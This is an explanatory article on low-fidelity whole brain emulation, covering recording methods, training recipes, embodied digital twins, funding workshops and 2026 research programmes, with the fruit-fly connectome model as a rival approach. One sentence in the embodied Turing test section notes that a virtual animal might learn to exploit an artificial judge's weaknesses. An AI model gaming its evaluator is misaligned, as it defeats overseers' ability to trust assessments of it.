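# Low-fidelity whole brain emulation: building human-like models from neural recordings and behaviour

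## What low-fidelity emulation means and where the idea came from

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain does. The target may be a particular person's or animal's brain, or a typical brain of the species. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and found models of the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly that reproduce a few specific behaviours, but only proofs of concept for mice and humans.

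There are two broad ways to emulate a brain. In the high-fidelity approach, researchers map which neurons connect to which (the map is called a connectome), add models of how the cells and their junctions, the synapses, work, and simulate the brain from these parts. In the low-fidelity or "lo-fi" approach, they record a subject's brain activity and behaviour while the subject sees, hears and acts, then train a machine-learning model to reproduce both. Much of the interest in the lo-fi approach comes from people worried about AI safety. They hope that software modelled on human brains would have human values as well as human abilities, and that training on recordings would take fewer years than mapping the wiring.

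### The 2008 roadmap

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, had a long history in science fiction but a short one in research when Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a technical roadmap for it in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the roadmap grew out of a workshop there in May 2007.

Their plan has three stages. First, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into sections and image them finely enough to see the thinnest nerve fibres; the workshop's participants settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces the cells, identifies the synapses and estimates the quantities that govern each one. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model, along with a simulated body and surroundings. The behaviour should follow from the parts, their connections and the local rules by which each part responds, so the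 engineers would not have to know why a patch of cortex is laid out as it is.

That works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which small events stop mattering for large ones. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up and dies away without following single atoms, but a turbulent fluid has no such separation. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the brain's cut-off somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside the cells. The low-fidelity route in effect assumes a much coarser cut-off. Sandberg and Bostrom mention one such possibility, that the activity of small columns of cortex matters and single neurons can be ignored, but they rate it as less likely.

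They also set out success criteria in ascending levels. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two. Next comes a model with the right general kinds of brain activity, such as sleep and waking. This is followed by the species-generic emulation, which has the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and then the individual emulation, which resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Low-fidelity projects skip the lowest levels and aim directly for one of these last two, though proposals differ on which.

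### Emulation and simulation

Whether the result deserves the name "emulation" is a fair question, and the roadmap contains a formal answer. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain as a system with an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next under inputs I and gives off outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, *simulates* the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs as the brain, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings do.

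Training on recordings aims at the first of these. The recordings contain samples of O and a partial, noisy view of x, and the training procedure searches for an F and a G that fit. By the strict definition, then, a low-fidelity emulation is a simulation until somebody shows that its internal workings correspond to the brain's. Zanichelli and colleagues use the strict definition and reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which picks up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The looser usage has persisted, though calling these models "low-fidelity"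 partly acknowledges the difference.

Neither route can produce a model that matches the brain exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

### What the recordings measure

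How much of the brain's state a recording reveals depends on the instrument. Five methods matter here.

| Method | What it measures | Spatial scale | Time scale | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | One to a few millimetres, across the whole brain | Seconds | Humans; also monkeys and rodents |
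| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Humans; also animals |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields just outside the head | Several millimetres to centimetres | Milliseconds | Humans |
| Implanted electrodes | Voltages close to neurons, down to single spikes | Single neurons, typically hundreds to a few thousand at once | Milliseconds or finer | Rodents and monkeys; human patients |
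| Calcium imaging | Light from indicator molecules that respond to calcium in active neurons | Single neurons, up to about a million at once | Often 1 to 30 images a second | Worms, fruit flies, zebrafish larvae, mice |

Methods that record activity across the whole human brain have low resolution. Researchers identified about 16,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, which is about the largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution. An fMRI scan produces a single number for a block of that size about once a second. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that fMRI and EEG cannot supply the detail that emulation requires. But a low-fidelity project aimed at humans can hardly avoid using them, because implanted electrodes reach only small patches of the brain and are used only in clinical settings.

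Researchers can record more of the brain in animals. Calcium imaging has reached about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and roughly half the neurons in *C. elegans*. In mice, the record is a million neurons, or about 1% of the brain. These sessions last minutes to hours, often with the animal's head fixed in place, and the imaging is too slow to catch every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method had recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

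### How to tell whether a learned model is any good

An *encoding model* uses what a subject sees, hears or does to predict the brain activity that an instrument will record, much as a program might use the weather and the time of day to predict a family's hourly electricity use.

The program might have memorised its examples. To check, its author fits it on some weeks and scores it on weeks left out of the fitting, which is called a *held-out test*. Brain researchers likewise keep back some of the pictures, stories or recording sessions for testing.

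Even a very good program will miss some of the readings, because two equally cold Tuesday evenings can differ if somebody baked a cake on one of them. A brain's response to the same picture also varies from one showing to the next. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach given this variation. If the repeatable part of the response has variance S, and the trial-to-trial noise is independent of it and has variance N, no model given only the stimulus can explain more than S/(S+N) of the variance in single trials. If S and N are equal, the limit is 50%, or a correlation of about 0.71. Averaging four repeats cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the limit to 80%, or a correlation of about 0.89. How good a correlation of 0.6 is therefore depends on the data set's noise ceiling.

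Then the family buys an electric car. The program did well on every held-out week, but it now goes badly wrong because none of those weeks had a car in them. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those it is used in, and an ordinary held-out test does not detect it. A model trained on people watching films in a scanner would have the same problem if someone used it to predict how they behave in a quarrel. The problem is acute for an emulation because most of its value would be in situations that nobody recorded.

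### From imitating brains to "lo-fi uploading"

The low-fidelity idea spread largely outside academic neuroscience. A Reddit commentator called starspawn0 wrote about a possible unexpected path to strong AI, and about a year later, in 2018, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen took it up on gwern.net in the essay *WBE and DRL* (whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning). Branwen thought that people were choosing between two extremes, letting a neural network learn everything from scratch or scanning a brain neuron by neuron, and overlooking the options in between. Brain recordings could serve as extra training data. Eye-tracking could teach a network which parts of a road scene human drivers attend to, and EEG from people listening to music could supplement the audio as a description of the music.

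Branwen wanted to capture what brains have in common, not to copy a particular person, so the essay treated each person's recordings as one sample and explicitly distinguished this imitation from emulation. Branwen suspected that a simpler method with more data would do better on most tasks, and was surprised that the prototypes worked at all. The essay's more ambitious claim was that a network that learned to imitate human brains might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, long before anyone managed to scan a brain and run it.

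A later proposal on the same site, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, does aim to emulate individuals. One large network, using a design called AUNN, would learn from every available kind of data on many brains and then be specialised to one person with a limited amount of scanning. Existing data are poorly suited to this because the single-neuron recording comes from one mouse, the EEG from a second and the wiring slices from a third, and some brain regions have almost no data in any animal. The proposal also relies on tissue scans where they exist, so it is only partly a low-fidelity approach.

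In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, invited thirty researchers to a two-day meeting in Oxfordshire. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) includes a project called Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads, with an estimated cost of about $10 million. The group wanted to record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, fit a neural network to the recordings, and compare the resulting virtual twin with the real two-year-old mouse on tasks new to both. The plan also included a connectome scan as a check on the twin, so this version of the idea still relied partly on scanning too. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4* (2023) lists Branwen, Jacob Cannell and Robert Long among the people interested, together with a possible funder. The project came sixth of eight in the participants' vote, and the development grants, of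 $1,000 to $3,000, went to the top three.

One member of the group later explained the group's reasoning on the forum LessWrong, in a comment on Steven Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Byrnes doubted that anyone could emulate a brain from its components without understanding what they do. The commenter agreed that the bottom-up approach looked hopelessly expensive, but argued that if safe AI needs only a system that functions like a brain, researchers should train for that function directly.

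### The 2024 workshop and its estimates

The fullest comparison of the routes comes from a second Foresight workshop, which about sixty people attended in Berkeley on 21 and 22 May 2024. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) includes a talk on connectomics under the "lo-fi" heading, so the boundaries between the routes are still unclear. Other talks fit the label better. Catalin Mitelut of New York University planned to record the brains and behaviour of freely moving rodents and train a model, similar to a language model, to predict both. Patrick Mineault of the Mila institute in Montreal thought there might already be nearly enough data for such large models. He equated about a million hours of neural recordings with a trillion tokens, the fragments of text on which language models train. His optimism depends heavily on this conversion rate of nearly 280 tokens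 per second of recording.

Participants then drew up a joint table of benefits and risks. They claimed that the low-fidelity route could produce a human-like, aligned AGI, possibly even if AGI is only a few years away. Such a model would run on current machine-learning methods and so would be easy to modify, and researchers could also use it to correct a high-fidelity emulation whose activity had strayed from the original's. They listed a lack of data as the first risk, followed by the difficulty of covering all the relevant tasks and behaviours and of making the model robust outside its training distribution. They also worried that large collections of brain and behavioural data invite abuse, and that it would be harder to tell whether such a system could suffer.

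The cost and time estimates in the document's joint comparison differ from those in the separate working groups' summaries.

| Target | Lo-fi, joint comparison | Lo-fi working group | Hi-fi, joint comparison | Hi-fi working group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | $20 million or more, 4 years | $5–10 million for mouse studies | No figure | $30–400 million for a connectome; data in 2–5 years |
| Macaque | $100 million, 5–6 years | No figure | No figure | No figure |
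| Human | $1–2 billion, 7 years | 20 years for comprehensive modelling | $2–4 billion, 10 years | Billions of dollars for a connectome; data in 5–15 years |

In the joint comparison, the low-fidelity route to a human is cheaper and three years faster. The group that had worked on that route at the meeting estimated 20 years. The high-fidelity group expected to have its human data at least five years sooner, but it would still have had to turn the data into a running model, so the two estimates are for different milestones. The 7-year figure may also refer to something less than "comprehensive" modelling, but it comes with no success criterion, so it is unclear which level of the 2008 ladder would be reached in that time.

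The costs raise a similar doubt. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but the table's price is only 50 to 100 times higher. That could be right for a method that never tries to record every neuron, but it assumes that the need for data grows much more slowly than the number of neurons, which nobody had tested at this scale. Rao calls the numbers ballpark figures for comparison only and notes that the participants did not all agree on them.

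The same document announced a $1 million Lo-Fi WBE Mouse Brain Prize and proposed a programme of grants and a grand prize worth $20 million. Foresight promised the Mouse Brain Prize's rules, advisory board and application process in the coming months. None of these seems to have appeared, and Foresight does not seem to have awarded the prize. It did give Mitelut a grant for machine-learning models of rodent behaviour and a kind of Turing test of whether an artificial animal can be told apart from the real one it copies.

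## The case for fitting a model to recordings and behaviour

The argument for the low-fidelity route is that people would talk to an emulation, give it work and rely on its judgement, and only its responses matter for these purposes. In the notation of the 2008 roadmap, a model with its own inner rules F and G is as useful as one that uses the brain's rules f and g if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Its builders can therefore ignore any synapse that doesn't affect the outputs and search directly for rules that work. The argument is less convincing for someone who hopes to survive death as an upload, because they may also care about what goes on inside.

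Each recorded moment rules out the candidate models that would have responded differently, so those that remain after many varied moments should behave much like the subject. How many moments this takes depends on how orderly the subject's responses are. Suppose an animal responds to situations made up of 40 features, each present or absent. There are 2^40 such situations, about a trillion, and recording them all at one per second would take about 35,000 years. If the response to each situation were unrelated to the others, predicting them all would require recording every one. But if each feature simply adds a fixed amount to the response, 40 well-chosen situations are enough to work out all 40 amounts, apart from noise. Proponents are betting that brains are much closer to the orderly case and that large neural networks can find the order. Even in the orderly case, the situations must vary,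 because 40 nearly identical ones would leave most of the amounts unknown.

Engineers already copy functions this way between neural networks. In *distillation*, they train a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" without using the teacher's weights. The student often learns faster from those outputs than from the correct answers alone. The label "dog", chosen from a thousand categories, carries at most about 10 bits of information. If the teacher assigns a probability of 70% to dog, 25% to wolf and almost nothing to teapot, the student also learns that the dog looks more like a wolf than a teapot. In *WBE and DRL*, Branwen treats people as teachers of this kind. A person who labels a photograph provides one word, but their brain has responded to the whole picture, and a recording would capture some of that response.

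Brains are worse teachers than networks, though. An engineer can give a teacher network any input, as often as necessary, and read its complete output without noise. A person can spend only a limited number of hours in a scanner, and the recordings are noisy and partial.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, cites language models as further encouragement. These learned by imitating what people write, and after some fine-tuning they had abilities that nobody had designed. Dan Yamins, a Stanford psychologist and computer scientist interviewed in Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, notes that networks trained only to recognise objects or sounds, without any brain data, are among the best predictors of activity in the brain areas that do those jobs. He infers that there are not many different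 ways to solve the problems that brains solve. If so, researchers only need the recordings to identify the right solution among a few candidates.

Yamins does not claim that the networks and the brain carry out similar computations, because there is much debate about what that would mean. He wants to train directly on brain data because a network trained on a task resembles the brain only to the extent that the task shaped the brain.

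### A typical mind or a particular one

Proponents use this argument for both of the top levels in the 2008 roadmap, the typical mind and the copy of one individual.

To model the typical mind, Branwen's essay suggests a procedure like MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which searches for starting weights that let a network learn any of a family of related tasks with a little training. Here, each person is a task. Researchers would show many people the same pictures and record their brains, then adjust a shared "seed" network to match one person's brain activity slightly better before moving to the next person. After many rounds, the seed should have learned what the people have in common. Branwen also suggests using brain responses as a reward signal for things people find hard to label, such as moral judgements or a feeling of fairness.

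Mitelut aims to emulate individual organisms. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, Mitelut presented low-fidelity emulation as a possibly quicker way to upload a mind than recording all of an animal's neurons while it behaves naturally. The plan is to build behaviour models from precise data of several kinds and to use what neuroscientists know about decision-making to work out the minimum neural recording needed. Mitelut's rodent recordings at New York University last for weeks at a time, and the talk included preliminary findings. The plan seems to rely mostly on behaviour, and the result would be assessed with a "Turing test for agency".

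Progress towards modelling people in general can look like progress towards copying a particular person. Suppose that 80% of the repeatable variation in people's responses to a set of films is common to everyone and 20% is specific to each viewer. A model of the typical viewer could score very well by explaining that 80%, yet capture nothing that distinguishes one viewer from another. A copy of a particular person also has to capture the remaining 20%, which averaging across people removes.

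*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* argues that adapting a model of the typical mind to a particular person could take little additional data. Human brains develop from almost identical genomes and learn about the same world, so a model trained on many people should already get most of any one person's brain right. The differences that make someone a particular person may also be mostly in certain regions, since people's identities survive large changes in much of the brain but are very sensitive to damage in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers could therefore use the model to choose which regions of a new person's brain to scan, and would need fewer scans as the model improved. Image generation already works somewhat like this, in that a large general model needs only a few examples to learn a new style or face. However, there is no check on an emulated mind as quick as looking at a generated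 face to see whether it is right.

### The recipe

A project of either kind would go through much the same steps. A mouse in an arena makes a convenient example.

Researchers start by recording what reaches a mouse's senses, what its brain does and how it moves, using the same clock for all three. A mouse's neurons can respond to a flash of light within a tenth of a second, so if the video lagged behind the electrodes by that much, the response would seem to come before the flash. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording varied, natural behaviour in freely moving animals, including groups, in arenas that engineers can rebuild in a simulator.

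Engineers must next turn the recordings into tokens, for example by counting each neuron's spikes in 20-millisecond bins or by making every spike a token that gives the neuron and the time. They must also turn movements and video frames into tokens. A thousand neurons in 20-millisecond bins yield 50,000 counts a second, most of them zero. Mineault's estimate at the 2024 workshop allowed for fewer than 280 tokens a second. Whether there is enough data therefore depends partly on how far a tokeniser can compress the recordings without losing important information.

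Recordings from different brains also have to be aligned, because electrodes in two mice reach different cells and no neuron in the second mouse corresponds to number 17 in the first. Modellers can give each animal its own input layer, which translates its neurons into a set of shared variables. In the simplest version they assume that

yᵢ(t) ≈ Cᵢ z(t)

Here yᵢ(t) is a list of the activity of each neuron recorded in animal i at time t, and z(t) is a shorter list of the strength of each shared pattern at that time. The modellers fit a separate table of weights, Cᵢ, for each animal, with one weight for each pair of pattern and neuron.

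The Transmitter's essay on large models of neural activity, *Why neural foundation models work*, explains why such an alignment is possible. Much of what a brain area does shows up in patterns spread across many neurons, and researchers can recover the same patterns from different subsets of its cells. Animals that make the same movements or explore the same place also have similar patterns. These patterns often carry over to related tasks, but nobody can predict when they will. The minimum length of the list z varies greatly between species. Mineault and colleagues estimate that recordings contain about 30 reliably measurable dimensions for *C. elegans*, hundreds for zebrafish and 10,000 to a million for mice.

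With the data in this form, engineers train the network to predict the next step. They look for the weights that make this sum as large as possible:

J(θ) = Σ log P( y(t+1), a(t+1) | y(1:t), a(1:t), u(1:t); θ )

- J(θ) is the model's total score, and θ stands for all of its adjustable weights.
- The sum Σ runs over the recorded time steps, from t = 1 to T − 1, where T is the number of steps in the recording.
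- y(t) is the recorded neural activity at step t. It is only a part of the brain's full state x(t).
- a(t) is the action at step t, such as the angles of the mouse's joints.
- u(t) is the input at step t, meaning whatever the mouse sees, hears or touches.
- The notation 1:t means all steps from the first up to t. In practice, the model will have a limited memory and use only the most recent ones.
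- P( … | … ; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to what comes before the bar, given what comes after it.

For recordings from several animals, engineers add up the scores and tell the model which animal each recording belongs to.

Suppose the mouse reaches a junction and the model gives a left turn a probability of 80%. A left turn then adds log 0.8, or −0.22, to the score, and a right turn adds log 0.2, or −1.61. If the mouse goes left on 80% of such occasions, this model averages −0.50 per turn, whereas a model that gave the left turn 99% would average −0.93. A model scores best when its probabilities match the animal's real frequencies, so training does not force the model of a variable animal into a fixed routine.

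The logarithm also splits the score into two parts:

log P(y, a | past) = log P(y | past) + log P(a | y, past)

One part rewards predicting neural activity, and the other rewards predicting the action that goes with it. If modellers leave out y everywhere, the result is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to choose the action that the demonstrator chose. If they keep both parts, they have to balance them. With a thousand neurons and a few dozen joint angles, a model may improve its score more by predicting spikes slightly better than by getting the behaviour right. Engineers can give the action part more weight, but the formula doesn't specify how much.

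To adapt the trained model to one subject, researchers can keep most of the shared weights fixed and fit a new input layer, and perhaps a small part of the core, to that subject's recordings. Meta has already pooled fMRI recordings from more than 700 volunteers to train TRIBE v2, a model of the brain's responses to sights, sounds and language. It can predict the responses of people who were not among those volunteers. Without recordings from a new person, however, it cannot capture what is peculiar to that person's brain, so it succeeds only in modelling the typical mind.

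So far the model predicts what comes next from what a real mouse saw and did. Once it runs by itself, its view has to change when it turns its head, so it needs a simulated body and surroundings. Mineault and colleagues describe tools for building these. Physics simulators can run models of an animal's skeleton and muscles, software can read a real animal's posture from video, and engineers can rebuild an arena from photographs. A simulated camera at the position of the eyes gives a rough version of sight. Touch and smell are much harder to reproduce, which is a problem because a mouse finds its way largely by its whiskers and nose.

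Not everyone would leave the body until last. The *Transmitter* essay grants that a model could in principle learn the body's part from enough data, as one more transformation between brain and world, but argues that this is probably intractable in practice. The transformation depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps a lifetime's experience. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* goes further. It proposes replacing pure time-series predictors with models that have a body from the start, and in which a controller pursues goals that researchers have to infer.

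The last step is fine-tuning in the simulator. Engineers give the virtual mouse tasks that are rare or missing in the recordings and train it by imitation or by reward, much as companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot. This should make the model more robust, but it can also make it a less faithful emulation, because reward training moves it towards whatever scores well, which may not be what the mouse would have done. If a task is missing from the recordings, engineers also can't check the model's behaviour against the mouse's. The more of its ability the model gets from this step, the less reason there is to call it a copy of the mouse.

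### The embodied digital twin

Mineault and colleagues, who have published the most detailed version of the proposal, call the product of these steps an *embodied digital twin*. Participants at an earlier workshop had rated emulation as perhaps the most valuable thing neuroscience could do for AI safety, but also the least feasible. Mineault and colleagues therefore asked whether imitating brain activity, body and behaviour at a coarse level could give much of the same benefit.

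For the definition they go back to a footnote by Sandberg and Bostrom. Given the state x(T₀) of a brain and body at a starting time T₀, an effective simulation predicts a state x̂(t) such that

‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖ ≤ ε for all t > T₀

In words, the distance between the predicted state and the real one never exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. The simulation may start from several past moments instead of one, because the extra history can compensate for unmeasured variables.

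The modeller chooses what goes into the state x. Mineault and colleagues list neural activity, chemical influences on it, the position and speed of the limbs, and the connectome, which they include because it reflects the organism's accumulated memories. But a low-fidelity project does not measure the connectome, so its twin, like the model trained on a diary, would lack any memory that left no trace in the recordings.

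Chaos makes the definition too strict for any twin to meet for long, so Mineault and colleagues propose success criteria that allow for drift.

Over short periods, researchers can compare the twin with the animal directly. They put both in the same situation and compute the root-mean-square error between predicted and actual limb angles or neural activity, which is the square root of the average squared difference.

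Over longer periods, researchers would compare statistics. Weather forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they know how much rain to expect in a typical April, and a twin might likewise reproduce the "neural climate". One suitable measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P(k) log [P(k)/Q(k)], where P(k) is the share of time that the real animal spends in state k and Q(k) is the twin's share. Suppose a mouse rests for 50% of the time, walks for 30% and grooms for 20%. A twin with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% has a divergence of 0.09. A twin with the right shares has a divergence of zero even if it does these things in a senseless order, so researchers would also have to compare sequences of states.

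In the embodied Turing test, a judge watches real and virtual animals in a range of environments, including some absent from the training data, and tries to tell which are which. Because human judges are slow, Mineault and colleagues consider training artificial ones, but warn that a virtual animal might learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They would also test how the virtual animal adapts, for instance whether it learns what real animals learn, fails where they fail and transfers skills between tasks.

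These criteria suit a typical animal better than a particular one. Mineault and colleagues make this point about the embodied Turing test. A virtual beaver passes if it behaves as beavers do, even if the beaver it was modelled on would have behaved differently. To test a copy of one beaver, the judge would have to know that beaver and pick its copy out from copies of other beavers. Short-term prediction could show some individual differences, but only for the seconds or minutes before the model's behaviour diverges from the animal's.

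Mineault and colleagues are cautious about the benefits. Only a small share of possible intelligent systems would behave safely towards people, and they hope that brain data and a body will steer training towards that share. They say this premise needs careful examination. A twin is made with the same tools as an ordinary language model, so any advantage has to come from the extra constraints. They are more confident that virtual animals would help neuroscience, because researchers could try experiments on them first.

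### The programmes under way

Funders have begun to pay for models of this type, mostly for other reasons. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that networks trained on brain data will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and the brain-implant company Neuralink released or started work on such models in 2026.

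The Stanford Digital Brain Project, launched on 2 November 2026, is the most ambitious project of this kind in humans. The team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, or nine days of waking life. At the conversion rate Mineault used in 2024, all 14,000 hours would come to about 14 billion tokens, roughly a seventieth of the trillion tokens he had in mind.

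The team will use a 7-tesla fMRI scanner to measure where brain activity occurs and OPM-MEG to measure when. The scanner has a much stronger magnet than the usual hospital machine and resolves finer detail. OPM-MEG is magnetoencephalography with small sensors in a wearable helmet, which let people move more naturally. Participants will do the tasks in one machine and then in the other, so the model will have to combine measurements from two separate occasions. By the second, the participant may remember the scene.

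Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned campaigns, each of which will add a domain of mental life to the model. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, attend to parts of them, answer questions that test their memory and describe what they experienced. The team will measure how prediction improves with more data, train the model step by step across people, instruments and tasks, and use the results to design the next experiments. It will test the model on conditions kept out of training and on other groups' data, and compare it with simpler models. The team hopes the combined recordings will let the model infer activity at a finer resolution than either instrument measures, but this is still a hypothesis. It has promised to share its data, with controlled access where appropriate, and to release its models.

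The purpose of this work is medical, and it is not meant to produce a person. For example, doctors treat some cases of depression with magnetic pulses to the brain but do not know exactly where to aim them. With a good model, they could try out many targets at little cost. In the 2025 interview with Weiler, before the launch, Yamins said that the model would copy general processes of perception, memory and decision-making but would have no personality. He said that copying an individual was "quite beyond our capacities at this point".

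*The Transmitter* reported at the launch that questions remained about the project's scientific usefulness and its feasibility. Data collection had not started by 11 November. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that the team was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit participants. Yamins had said it "remains to be seen" whether a model of this kind can predict the brain's response to any situation.

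Doubts about the usefulness of these models are mainly about whether they help us understand the brain. In a published exchange in November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. The Transmitter's essay on neural foundation models cites a Jorge Luis Borges story about a map as large as the empire it depicts, from which nobody can learn anything. That is a serious worry for a scientist, but much less so for someone who wants an emulation, because they want something close to a full-size map.

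Another worry in the same essay applies to both. Most results so far come from one brain region during fairly similar tasks, or from several related regions during one task. Nobody knows yet whether one model can integrate recordings of the whole brain across many kinds of behaviour. Stanford's ten campaigns would be a good test of that.

Other medical and scientific projects have a narrower scope. Andreas Tolias's team at Stanford trains networks of about a billion parameters on simultaneous recordings of animals' neural activity, what the animals saw and what they did. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* presents these networks as a general tool for understanding the brain. UCSF Magazine's *Building a Silicon Brain* describes a model that would learn from many people's neural data so that an implant could restore a new patient's speech or movement from the first day, without long calibration.

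The company Netholabs is closer to the low-fidelity idea in its methods. It records detailed neural and behavioural data from living animals and intends to train the world's largest neural foundation models on them. It lists the Foresight Institute among its partners and affiliates. But its stated goal is general intelligence as efficient as a biological brain, and the products it mentions are more efficient AI, better robots and "personalized intelligence", which it does not explain. Netholabs does not seem to have published a technical report, so outsiders cannot judge how much it has recorded or how well its models predict.

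| Programme | Recordings | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Mitelut's rodent project | Weeks of natural behaviour, with neural data | Emulation of an individual animal |
| Netholabs | Neural activity and behaviour of living animals | More efficient and capable AI and robots |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project | 7-tesla fMRI, OPM-MEG and task behaviour from about 100 people | Neuroscience, later medicine |
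| Enigma Project | Neurons, visual input and behaviour in animals | Neuroscience |
| TRIBE v2 | fMRI from more than 700 people | Neuroscience and medicine; also better AI |
| UCSF "silicon brain" | Neural data from many people | Implants that work for any patient |

Mitelut's is the only one of the six that aims to emulate a person. The others may still supply data and methods for an emulation, but their goals give researchers little reason to put a model in a simulated body and test whether it behaves like the original.

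## Three rival views: map the wiring, understand the algorithms, or copy behaviour alone

Many people who want a brain emulation think recordings are the wrong place to start. Some would map the brain's wiring first. Others expect every attempt to fail until scientists understand the brain's algorithms. A third group would use no brain data and copy only what people say and do.

### Map the wiring

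Zanichelli and colleagues define emulation strictly, so a model that only matches the brain's outputs does not count as one. They grade models on seven dimensions, including how accurate the connections are, how many types of cell the model contains and whether its synapses change with experience. A network with artificial connections gets the lowest grade for wiring, however well it predicts behaviour. They measure accuracy separately because a model with all the right parts can still be a poor copy.

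The definition matters most in untested situations. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from the newsletter *Preserving Hope*, compares two kinds of program. An emulator for the Nintendo 64 games console copies the logic of its processor, memory and graphics hardware, so the console's games run on a laptop just as they did on the original. A weather simulation only roughly approximates the atmosphere, and it goes wrong when forecasters run it too far ahead. A low-fidelity emulation is more like the weather simulation. It may behave correctly for a while, but its builders can't easily tell where it will go wrong.

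But engineers designed the console and know which details its games depend on. The essay's author accepts that nobody knows which details matter in the brain, and the guarantee holds only for a model that includes enough detail.

Mapping also avoids a physical limit on recording. Researchers can record from a brain only while it is alive and working, but they can spend years imaging a preserved one under a microscope. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 review with Zanichelli, says the best optical recordings follow a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons says recording a whole mouse brain properly would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many, and a human brain would take 17.2 trillion.

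Mapping has become much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million. Technicians can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, which lets them trace neurons with light instead of electron beams. Protein "barcodes" can give each neuron its own colour, and Google has released software that does much of the checking.

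Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both wiring and activity. Once researchers have learned how wiring determines activity, they could apply that knowledge to wiring maps of larger brains.

### What a fly's wiring can predict

The best evidence for this plan comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's connectome into a working model of 127,400 neurons. That is about 91% of the neurons in the finished connectome, just above the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain" model.

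A connectome-based model takes its connections from the map and adds a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Shiu and colleagues used one of the simplest rules, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It works like a leaky bucket that tips over when it is full. Incoming spikes raise the cell's voltage, which slowly drains away again, and if it reaches a threshold the cell fires a spike of its own and returns to rest. For each neuron i, the model computes

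dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V)) / T,  dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

and whenever a neuron j that connects to i fires, gᵢ changes by wⱼᵢ.

- vᵢ is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and the threshold for firing is −45 millivolts.
- gᵢ is the input the neuron is currently receiving.
- T and τ set how fast the voltage and the input fade. They are 20 and 5 milliseconds.
- wⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from j to i in the connectome, multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. It is negative if j is an inhibitory neuron.

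A resting neuron fires if its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. The input fades faster than the voltage can respond, so a single spike can make the neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses or more. With fewer synapses, several spikes must add up.

The team could freely adjust only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. They took the others from earlier work and did not train the model on recordings or behaviour. Its successes are therefore hard to attribute to fitting, which is an advantage over a network with a billion trained weights.

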